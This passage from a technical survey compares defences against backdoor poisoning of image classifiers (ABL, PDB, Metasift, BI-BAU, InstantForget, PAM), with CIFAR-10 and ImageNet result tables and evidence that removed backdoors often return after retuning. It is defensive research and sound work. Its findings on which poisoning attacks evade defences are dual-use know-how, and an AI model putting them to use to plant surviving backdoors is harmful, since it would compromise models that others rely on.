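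1. Isolate. During early training, the defender minimises $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\bigr]$, where $\ell$ is the loss on a sample and $\gamma = 0.5$. If a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This holds most clean samples near 0.5, while the poisoned ones fall so quickly that they get past the threshold. The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.
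2. Unlearn. For the rest of training, they lower the loss on the other 99% and raise it on the isolated samples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_b}[\ell],$$

where $\hat D_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat D_c$ is everything else.

This is poison unlearning. Most of the poison normally stays in $\hat D_c$, and the network continues to learn from it. Li and colleagues argue that a few hundred isolated samples can outweigh the remaining poison because the trigger is linked to a single class, so the link is easy to break. They report that isolating 1% of the data was enough even when the attacker had poisoned half of the dataset.

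This argument does not apply to an all-to-all attack, and ABL did poorly against one in the FT-SAM comparison. On CIFAR-10, all-to-all BadNets kept an ASR of 40.7%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 44%. ABL also failed against Input-Aware and WaNet there, with ASRs above 90%. Those two failures matter less because both attacks require the attacker to run training, whereas ABL has the defender run it. ABL reduced the ASRs of the other seven attacks to below 1%.

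ABL's loss of accuracy is harder to excuse. Li and colleagues report that its networks are as accurate as those trained on clean data, but in the FT-SAM comparison they averaged only 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues suspect that mixing learning with unlearning damages the network.

### PDB and Metasift

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) also gives the defender control of training. Its method, Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), plants a second backdoor to override the attacker's. The defender adds a secret trigger to some of the training images and relabels these images by a reversible rule. If the rule adds one to each label, so that class 3 becomes class 4, the network learns to answer one class higher when the trigger is present. When the network is in use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and subtracts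 one from the answer.

If an input contains both the attacker's trigger and the defensive trigger, the two backdoors compete, and the defender, who controls training, can make theirs stronger. PDB therefore suppresses the malicious backdoor when the model is used, rather than searching for the poisoned samples. The protection depends on adding the defensive trigger to every input and keeping it secret from attackers.

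Metasift acts before training and tries to extract a clean subset from a dataset that may contain poisoned samples. Most other defences assume that such a subset is already available.

### Testing defences on larger datasets

Nearly all of the results so far come from CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, which have small images and at most 200 classes. This is normal for the field. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defences and found that 73% had been evaluated only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). About 5% reported running time, and none of the five most commonly tested attacks was newer than 2021.

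Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K to see whether published defences work under harder conditions. They tested 16 defences with public code against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a single adversarial pattern as its trigger. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacker poisoned 0, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20% of the data. Every defence ran with the default settings in its official code. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time.

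On MNIST, NAD and PDB both kept accuracy above 90% and reduced the ASR to roughly 10–18%. The differences were much larger on CIFAR-100. The next table gives percentages averaged over attacks and architectures. Without any defence, the networks trained on clean data averaged 80% accuracy, and the five attacks averaged an ASR of about 74%. Trap and Replace is a training-time defence that steers the backdoor into a small part of the network and then replaces that part.

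| Defence on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 1% poison | Accuracy, 20% poison | ASR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 40.2 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 26.2 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 | 62.1 | 25.0 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 60.5 | 20.7 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 55.2 | 18.1 | 48.4 | 17.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 | 46.5 | 95.3 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 9.1 | 68.3 |

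NAD and PDB offer the best compromise between accuracy and ASR, but neither performs well. Both lost at least 15 points of accuracy once the data contained poison and left an ASR of 20 to 37%. I-BAU, which trains the network to resist a single adversarial change applied to all inputs, held the ASR near 25% at every poisoning rate but halved accuracy, even when there was no backdoor. ABL's accuracy fell from 70% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 18% with 20% poisoned.

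NAD and PDB have better averages at higher poisoning rates, probably because those averages leave out Narcissus, one of the attacks the two defences handled worst. Narcissus poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up just 1% of CIFAR-100, so the attack cannot reach the higher rates. Both defences reduced the ASR of simple patch and overlay attacks to 1% or less.

Results also varied with architecture. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on the DenseNet but about 51% on the vision transformer. Many of the other defences also did worst on the transformer.

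#### ImageNet-1K

Most defences failed on ImageNet-1K. The undefended networks had an average accuracy of about 69%. The AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks hardly worked on this dataset even without a defence, so the comparison relies on BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

| Defence on ImageNet-1K | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 1% poison | Accuracy, 20% poison | ASR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
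| I-BAU | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| NAD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| ABL | 69.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7 | 14.6 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Metasift | 70.9 | 70.8 | 0.2 | 70.8 | 1.4 |

A network that predicts the same class for every image gets 0.1% accuracy on 1,000 classes. This behaviour probably explains the odd ASR figures for NAD and ABL, because such a network has an ASR of 100% if the class it predicts is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average of exactly 50% would then mean that half of the ruined networks always predicted the target class. These ASR figures therefore don't measure whether the backdoor was removed.

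The table omits PDB because it did not finish within the ten-hour limit on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift gave a usable network on that dataset, with an accuracy of 66 to 80% depending on the architecture and an ASR of at most 1.4%. But Metasift failed on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was around 12% and the ASR rose to 68% as the attacker added poisoned data. Abad and colleagues do not explain why it worked on the hardest dataset and failed on an easier one, but its default settings may suit ImageNet-1K better.

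The study also scored how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB were the most consistent. However, the score does not account for accuracy. I-BAU ranked well partly because it severely damaged the ImageNet networks, and PDB had no ImageNet results.

#### How much the study can settle

The main reason for caution is that the defences were run with their default settings. Abad and colleagues argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, because few papers explain how to pick settings for an unknown attack, but they accept that it probably understates how well several defences work. NAD is a plausible example. It was developed on a small network for CIFAR-10, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and on ImageNet-1K it ruined networks that had never been poisoned, which looks more like unsuitable training settings than a failure to remove backdoors.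 I-BAU also failed in opposite ways in the two studies. In the FT-SAM comparison on Tiny ImageNet, it preserved most of the network's accuracy but left an ASR of 60.5%, while on ImageNet-1K it removed the backdoor but also almost all of the network's accuracy.

Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

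The study's 16 defences also leave out many of the strongest candidates, including ANP, RNP, SAU, TSBD, ULRL, FT-SAM and D3. The study gives good reason to doubt that results on CIFAR-10 will carry over to larger datasets, but it cannot show how these omitted methods would perform there.

The ranked defences also require different kinds of access. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can use NAD or I-BAU if they have a few clean images, but they cannot use Metasift, ABL or PDB, because they have neither the training data nor control over the training. A company training on images scraped from the web can use any of the five. Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K is useful to that company, but the person with the downloaded model still has no defence that worked at that scale.

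## Which defence removes which attack

A defence tends to remove some backdoors almost completely and leave others almost intact, so two defences with similar average attack success rates (ASRs) can fail on different attacks. There are now enough published CIFAR-10 results to compare defences attack by attack.

### Eight attacks on one network

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, attacked a ResNet-18 in eight ways and gave each defence clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. The table shows the ASR, in percent, after each defence, and the last two columns give averages over the eight attacks. The BI-BAU row is for the untargeted version, which can be used without knowing the target class.

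| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Refool | Input-Aware | ISSBA | SIG | Narcissus | Average ASR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 89.9 |
| CLP | 6.1 | 92.1 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 70.4 |
| I-BAU | 1.5 | 46.4 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 93.6 | 99.7 | 33.8 | 86.8 |
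| Neural Cleanse | 1.4 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 99.6 | 80.9 | 28.1 | 89.2 |
| RNP | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 71.9 | 99.5 | 23.3 | 86.6 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.6 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 20.6 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 83.3 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 85.1 |
| ANP | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 97.5 | 15.3 | 85.8 |
| SAU | 2.4 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 35.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 83.8 |
| BI-BAU | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 85.6 |

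All of these defences cut the ASR of BadNets to about 6% or less, so they differ mainly in their effect on accuracy. RNP raised it slightly, from 90.0% to 90.2%, while ANP lowered it by 4.3 points and CLP by 12.7.

SIG and Narcissus, both clean-label attacks, account for most of the differences between the averages. RNP and I-BAU left attack success rates of 72 to 100% on these two. Against Narcissus, RNP also lowered accuracy by almost 12 points without weakening the backdoor. ANP nearly removed SIG but not Narcissus, while SAU and BTI-DBF did better against Narcissus than against SIG. Across the other six attacks, ANP averaged 2.2% and RNP 2.5%, close to BI-BAU's 1.4%.

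BI-BAU's lead therefore comes almost entirely from two attacks, and it needed attack-specific settings for both. Zhu and colleagues were also testing their own method, so a real defender might get worse results than those in the bottom row.

They criticise the other defences more harshly than their results support. They write that I-BAU performs poorly against most attacks, but it left the attack success rate below 13% for five of the eight. They also write that most defences perform poorly against Refool, but ANP, SAU and RNP all reduced its success rate to about 4% or less.

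Some figures are inconsistent. For BTI-DBF on Narcissus, the table gives 1.44% and the text gives 80.88%; the printed average fits the table. In a second comparison, with ten attacks, BTI-DBF leaves Blended at 82.6% instead of 5.6%. Its accuracy is also five points higher in that comparison, so these may be two separate runs, one of which failed. SAU's result on ISSBA changes from 12.1% to 2.7%, and BI-BAU's on Narcissus from 2.2% to 9.9%. A gap of a few points between two defences in the table is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

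The second comparison adds Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which leave the true labels on some triggered images. Before any defence, their ASRs were 84.9% and 88.0%.

| Defence | ASR, Adap-Blend | ASR, Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 30.4 | 16.8 |
| ANP | 17.3 | 32.9 |
| RNP | 12.3 | 73.5 |
| SAU | 5.5 | 31.9 |
| BI-BAU | 2.5 | 14.9 |

Zhu and colleagues also tested an idealised defender who fine-tunes with real triggered images. This cut the attack success rate to 0% for SIG, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch and to 0.5% for Narcissus, while average accuracy across all ten attacks fell by only three points. These backdoors are therefore fairly easy to remove with the real trigger, and the main difficulty is finding a good enough substitute for it.

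BI-BAU gives weaker results on a vision transformer. Zhu and colleagues trained the image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Over ten attacks, untargeted BI-BAU left an average ASR of 5.4% and lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 87.1%. Accuracy fell by 22 points for Blended and 20 for SIG, and Narcissus still had an ASR of 21.5%. The targeted version did better, with an average ASR of 2.9% and an accuracy of 89.5%, although knowing the target class had not helped on the ResNet-18. The researchers tested no other defence on this network.

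### Orthogonality and linearity

To explain why SIG and Narcissus are harder to remove than BadNets, Zhu and colleagues draw on *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which treats a poisoned network as learning two tasks. The network learns the backdoor within about ten passes through the data, then learns to classify clean images more slowly.

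Let $\theta_b^*$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c^*$ the weights after it has also learned the clean task. A backdoor is orthogonal if, for every triggered image $x_b$,

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b;\, \theta_b^*) \perp (\theta_c^* - \theta_b^*).$$

The gradient on the left shows which changes in the weights would affect the network's output on the triggered image. The difference on the right is the change that clean training actually makes. To a first approximation,

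$$f(x_b;\, \theta_c^*) \approx f(x_b;\, \theta_b^*) + \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\, \theta_b^*),\; \theta_c^* - \theta_b^* \bigr\rangle,$$

and orthogonality makes the last term zero. Clean training then leaves the output on triggered images unchanged, and the backdoor survives. In practice, Zhang and colleagues count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal. BadNets had an angle of 72° after ten passes and 79° at the end of training.

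In a highly linear backdoor, the network's output on poisoned inputs is close to a linear function of the input, and a single hyperplane separates the region where the backdoor operates from the region where the network behaves normally. BadNets had a linearity score of 0.99.

To test the two-task description, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on BadNets data for ten passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy rose to 91%, and the ASR stayed at 100%. This fits the description, but in BackdoorBench, fine-tuning on 5% of the data usually removes BadNets, so whether the backdoor survives must also depend on how the network is trained.

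Zhang and colleagues tested 12 defences against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Some of these defences repair a network, while others only detect backdoored networks or triggered inputs. All of them worked against BadNets, but each failed against at least one attack. Attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity were particularly hard to defend against. They could also make an old attack harder to remove by changing these properties. Their label-specific poisoning variant made patch attacks less orthogonal and more resistant to NAD.

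When orthogonality is low, the backdoor and clean tasks overlap, so pruning or reversing the backdoor also damages the clean task. This may be why RNP lost so much accuracy on Narcissus, a low-orthogonality attack.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Zhang and colleagues report that SIG evaded every method they tested for detecting backdoored networks, but that the other types of defence, including pruning and fine-tuning, succeeded. In the TSBD comparison, plain fine-tuning reduced SIG to 2.4% and I-BAU reduced it to 3.7%, but Zhu and colleagues report 93.6% for I-BAU. Neural Cleanse and RNP failed on SIG in both comparisons.

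Overlap may mainly hurt defences that have to isolate the backdoor, such as RNP and Neural Cleanse. It might help fine-tuning, because clean training can disturb a backdoor that shares directions with the clean task. Refool doesn't fit this explanation, because fine-tuning almost never removes it even though Zhu and colleagues also class it as having low orthogonality.

### Counting successes over many networks

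The evidence on Refool comes from Xu and colleagues, who repeated each attack with several random seeds in BackdoorBench. They counted a backdoor as cleared if the attack success rate after the defence was 5% or less. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD cleared BadNets in all 33 runs, across 11 networks. Against Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojanNN, the same defences cleared the backdoor in one of 69 runs.

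Testing these defences on BadNets alone could therefore give perfect results for methods that almost always fail on other attacks. The difference in results between BadNets and the other attacks is too consistent to be due to random seeds.

ANP did much better on the four difficult attacks, clearing each in at least half of its runs, although BackdoorBench had used the attack success rate to choose ANP's pruning threshold. I-BAU and SAU also cleared Blended in at least half of their runs. Neural Cleanse cleared BadNets in only eight of 11 runs, presumably because it repairs a network only after flagging a target class.

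The learning rate used to train the backdoored network also affects whether a defence works. BackdoorBench normally lowers the rate gradually during training. When Xu and colleagues kept it constant, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 runs. For WaNet, BackdoorBench's default is a constant rate, and the three defences succeeded in 21 of the 24 runs where the attack had worked. When the rate was lowered gradually, they succeeded in all 33 runs.

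Xu and colleagues also trained eight BadNets networks outside BackdoorBench, using an ordinary ResNet-18 and poisoning 5% of the data instead of 10%. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one of them. The average attack success rate was 37% after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD, compared with about 1.5% in BackdoorBench. So even BadNets, the easiest backdoor in the literature to remove, is easy to remove only under certain training conditions.

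### InstantForget and a partial rerun

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) tried to run 12 BackdoorBench defences on a ResNet-18 with four attacks and three seeds. Only Fine-Pruning, I-BAU, NAD and NPD (which adds a small trained layer to the network) finished every run. The table gives their ASR and average accuracy in percent, with Yu's own method and a network retrained on clean data for comparison.

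| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SIG | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 20.7 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 9.9 | 94.2 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 58.1 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 92.5 |
| NAD | 10.4 | 17.1 | 94.7 | 9.9 | 94.1 |
| NPD | 62.9 | 12.7 | 46.5 | 24.1 | 93.1 |
| InstantForget | 0.7 | 0.0 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| Retraining on clean data | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 95.3 |

Some of these results differ greatly from those of other groups. I-BAU left WaNet at 82.4% here but at 2.8% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. I-BAU's result on SIG had a standard deviation of 42 points over three seeds, so a single run could have suggested that it works very well or not at all.

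Three of the results for Fine-Pruning and NAD are within half a point of 10% and barely vary between seeds. The way they were measured may explain this. If the test for these defences included triggered images that already belonged to the target class, a network with no backdoor would score about 10%, because each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. In that case, Fine-Pruning and NAD may have removed SIG completely, which would again suggest that SIG is not always difficult to remove.

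Of the remaining defences, ANP stopped with a software error, and CLP, Neural Cleanse, plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, SAU and FST produced no usable final logs. RNP completed six of its 12 runs, all with an accuracy of about 10%, and BadNets still had an ASR of 100%. A network that assigns every image to the target class would get these scores. RNP puts a copy of the network into much the same state before learning what to prune, so the fault may lie in how the code ran, though a defender using published code could run into the same problem.

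#### Why removing one direction was not enough

Before introducing InstantForget, Yu tested a simpler defence using the real triggers. A trigger shifts an image's features, and this defence finds the main direction of the shift and deletes it. This reduced BadNets to 13.9% but left WaNet at 68.3%, Blended at 88.8% and SIG at 94.1%.

For all four attacks, the direction was almost parallel to the classifier's weights for the target class, with a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97. The trigger therefore used the same route to the target class as clean images of that class. Overlap at this layer can't explain why some attacks are harder to remove than others, because it was just as strong for BadNets.

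Yu explains the difference by the scores. Let $m$ be the target class's lead over the next class on a triggered image. Deleting the direction lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the best competing score by $\delta_o$, so the network changes its answer only if

$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o.$$

If the target leads by 8 points, and the deletion lowers its score by 5 and raises the best competitor's by 2, the target still wins by 1. Over the 12 networks, the average remaining lead, $m - (\delta_t + \delta_o)$, correlated at −0.98 with the share of triggered images that changed class. The strong correlation is unsurprising, because an image changes class when its remaining lead falls below zero. This is also why finding the right direction is not enough when the network is very confident in the target class.

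#### Replacing suspicious features

InstantForget leaves the weights unchanged and filters the features whenever the network is in use. It measures how far an image's features $h$ are from the average clean features $\mu$,

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how clean features normally vary. The defender sets a threshold that flags about 10% of clean images. If an image exceeds it, InstantForget replaces the image's features with the average features of clean images from outside the target class.

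InstantForget doesn't need triggered images once it is in use, but Yu used them to choose the settings, and the defender must know the target class to compute the replacement features. All flagged images receive the same features and therefore the same prediction, so the method blocks the attack but doesn't recover the correct labels. Accuracy on the target class also fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

With the same settings, the average ASR was below 1% on three other architectures, but 72.0% on EfficientNet-B0 and 89.1% on VGG16-BN, where few triggered images exceeded the threshold. An attacker who expected the defence could defeat it by training the network to keep triggered features close to the clean average. The ASR then stayed at 99.6% even though InstantForget flagged 97% of triggered images, so the network must have been assigning the replacement features to the target class.

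### How much clean data, and from where?

In most of these comparisons, the defender has 5% of the training set, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested much smaller sets of two, ten or 100 images per class. It ran each defence on five random subsets.

Their own method assumes that the defender can reproduce the real trigger. The defender adds it to the clean images, keeps the correct labels and computes the loss. For each filter with weights $\theta_i$, they take the average size of the gradient,

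$$\xi_i = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_i} L\|_1}{n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of weights in the filter, and prune the filter with the largest value. They repeat this until accuracy falls below a set limit or the loss stops improving on validation images, then fine-tune on both clean and triggered images with correct labels.

The table shows percentages averaged over four attacks, BadNets, Blended, LF and BPP. BPP's trigger reduces the number of colours in the image. The network is a PreAct-ResNet18. Before any defence, it had an average ASR of 98.4% and an accuracy of 92.5%.

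| Defence | 2 per class: ASR | 2 per class: accuracy | 10 per class: ASR | 10 per class: accuracy | 100 per class: ASR | 100 per class: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 78.8 | 53.4 | 89.3 | 43.9 | 91.9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 27.2 | 83.0 | 28.8 | 88.6 | 24.5 | 91.9 |
| NAD | 41.2 | 61.2 | 51.5 | 88.1 | 32.6 | 91.2 |
| FT-SAM | 5.6 | 47.2 | 3.7 | 81.8 | 5.3 | 91.6 |
| ANP | 21.4 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 85.4 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
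| Gradient-based pruning | 32.5 | 88.6 | 16.6 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 90.8 |

With only two images per class, FT-SAM removed the backdoors but lost almost half of the network's accuracy, while ANP kept most of the accuracy but left Blended with an ASR of 47% and LF with 34%. With ten images per class, ANP reduced the average ASR to 3.6% and kept more accuracy than FT-SAM. With 100, FT-SAM is probably the better choice for a defender who can accept an ASR of about 5%, since it was nearly six points more accurate. More data barely helped plain fine-tuning against Blended, whose ASR never fell below 95%.

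Gradient-based pruning left a higher average ASR than ANP and FT-SAM at every size, even though it had access to the trigger. It was weakest against BPP, leaving an ASR of 38 to 48%, while plain fine-tuning left less than 3%. However, it was better at restoring the correct labels, probably because it fine-tunes on correctly labelled triggered images. With 100 images per class, it classified 72% of Blended's triggered images correctly, compared with 60% for ANP and 58% for FT-SAM.

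The results also varied with architecture. On VGG19-BN, gradient-based pruning left BadNets with an ASR of 26% even with 100 images per class, while ANP left 0.4%. On GTSRB, gradient-based pruning, ANP and FT-SAM all performed poorly on EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNet-V3. LF had an ASR of only 13.1% on VGG19-BN before any defence, so Dunnett and colleagues' results provide little evidence about removing LF from that network. That figure also supports the lower of the two conflicting figures in the TSBD and OTBR papers.

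The source of the clean images can matter as much as their number. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, point out that most papers take these images from the training data, so the network has already seen them. They compared these with four alternatives a real defender might face: unseen images from the same dataset, synthetic images, images with altered brightness and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken pictures from ImageNet. They kept the set size at 5% and tested seven defences against seven attacks, with five runs each.

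Every defence preserved accuracy best when it used images from the training data, and accuracy fell as the images became less like that data. ANP and NPD, which change the network relatively little, lost less accuracy than the fine-tuning methods.

Unfamiliar images sometimes helped to remove the backdoor, most clearly when plain fine-tuning was used against Blended. Wei and colleagues suggest that these images push the weights further from their backdoored values. This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning barely changes a network that already classifies the clean images well. For attacks that familiar images already removed, unfamiliar ones lowered the ASR in some cases and raised it in others.

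The usual practice of taking clean images from the training set therefore probably overstates how well defences preserve accuracy in use, and may understate how well plain fine-tuning removes Blended. Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which uses the backdoored network to learn a transformation that makes the available images more like the original training data. They report that it improves results across the different sources.

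## Whether a removed backdoor comes back

The attack success rates (ASRs) so far were measured immediately after the network was repaired. A low ASR means that the trigger no longer changes the network's answers, but the weights may still hold most of what the network needs to respond to it. In that case, a little further training could bring the backdoor back. People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own data, which they may not have fully checked.

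Two NeurIPS 2024 papers looked for hidden remnants of the backdoor in repaired networks. Min, Qin and colleagues retrained the networks in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, while Zhu, Liang and Wu compared the networks' internal activations in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*.

### Retuning a repaired network

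Min's team trained repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five passes on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. The ASR after this training is the retuned ASR. They ran the same test on two controls. One was a network trained without poison. The other was a backdoored network that they had fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender could do only if they knew the trigger.

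The table gives percentages averaged over the BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and LC attacks on a ResNet-18, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. PAM is the defence proposed in the same paper.

| Network | ASR before retuning | Retuned ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
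| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |

Ordinary ASR barely predicted whether a backdoor would come back. FST, which some of the same researchers had developed a year earlier, reduced ASR to the level of a network that had never been poisoned, yet the backdoors came back almost completely.

The backdoors did not always return. On a ResNet-50, the attack success rate of BadNets reached only 18% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data, the rate for Blended stayed below 1% after ANP.

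### Path-Aware Minimization

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored weights $W_0$ with the repaired weights $W_1$ in varying proportions, $(1-t)W_0 + tW_1$, and measured the ASR of each mixture. For most defences, the ASR rose above 20% once backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the network repaired with the real trigger, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that most defences stop too early, as soon as the ASR is low, when the weights are still close to the backdoored ones. D3 is based on a similar idea, since it rewards distance from the backdoored weights.

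Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is a form of fine-tuning that keeps pushing the network away from $W_0$. The defender solves

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2};\; x\right),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $W$ is the current weights and $\rho$ is a step length. At each update they take a step from $W$ back towards the backdoored weights, compute the gradient there, and apply it to $W$. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient still has something to correct after the ASR at $W$ itself has fallen. The training data are clean images and images carrying triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels.

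FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a displaced point, but it reaches that point by moving in the direction that most increases the loss. When Min's team combined FT-SAM with BTI-DBF's images, ASR after retuning averaged 96.5%, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by five points on Tiny ImageNet, where the average retuned ASR was 7.5%. A longer step gives more protection but lowers accuracy. For Blended on CIFAR-10, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the retuned ASR from 33.3% to 0.3% and lowered the repaired network's accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. The researchers suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a floor such as 92%, which a defender can do without the trigger. However, their main CIFAR-10 results use 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two.

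### The backdoor existence coefficient

Retuning changes the network in order to test it. Zhu, Liang and Wu instead measure how closely a repaired network still resembles the backdoored one when it processes triggered images. They first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network with the largest trigger-activated change. They then compare these neurons' activations between networks, using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score that is 1 for identical activations. If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks at layer $l$, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is

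$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $S_{A,A}^{(l)}$ is the backdoored network's similarity to itself. Suppose that at one layer the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean network 0.4. That layer contributes $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or 0.67. A coefficient of 1 means that the repair changed nothing, and 0 means that the repaired network is no more like the backdoored one than a clean network is. Only a researcher can calculate it, because it requires the trigger, the backdoored network and a clean network.

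The BEC was often high even when the ASR was close to zero. It was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly cuts the backdoor off by resetting the classifier, while the other three resemble adversarial training and change the activations.

They also checked whether a slightly altered trigger could set off a repaired network without any change to its weights. When they had full access to the weights, the ASR rose by an average of 77 points across six defences on CIFAR-10. But the same procedure also worked on clean networks, as the next table of average ASRs (in percent) shows.

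| Network and dataset | Never poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |

Small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool almost any ordinary classifier, so most of the success on CIFAR-10 doesn't require a backdoor. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

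In a similar test by Min's team, the ASR rose by an average of 66 points for repaired networks and stayed low for clean ones. This contrast is partly due to the test's design. The first version of the test also fooled clean networks, so the team added a penalty for fooling the network repaired with the real trigger.

### Retuned ASR over ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, ran the largest retuning comparison, with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet using a ResNet-18, and nine on GTSRB using a VGG19. They use ideal unlearning, which has access to the real trigger, as the reference. The figures are average percentages.

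| Defence | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: retuned ASR | Tiny ImageNet: retuned ASR | GTSRB: retuned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 45.6 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5 | 68.3 | 76.0 | 35.5 |
| RNP | 27.2 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 73.3 |
| ANP | 17.1 | 51.4 | 82.0 | 63.5 |
| PAM | 12.9 | 45.2 | 64.6 | 31.9 |
| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 3.9 | 12.5 | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| Ideal unlearning | 0.4 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

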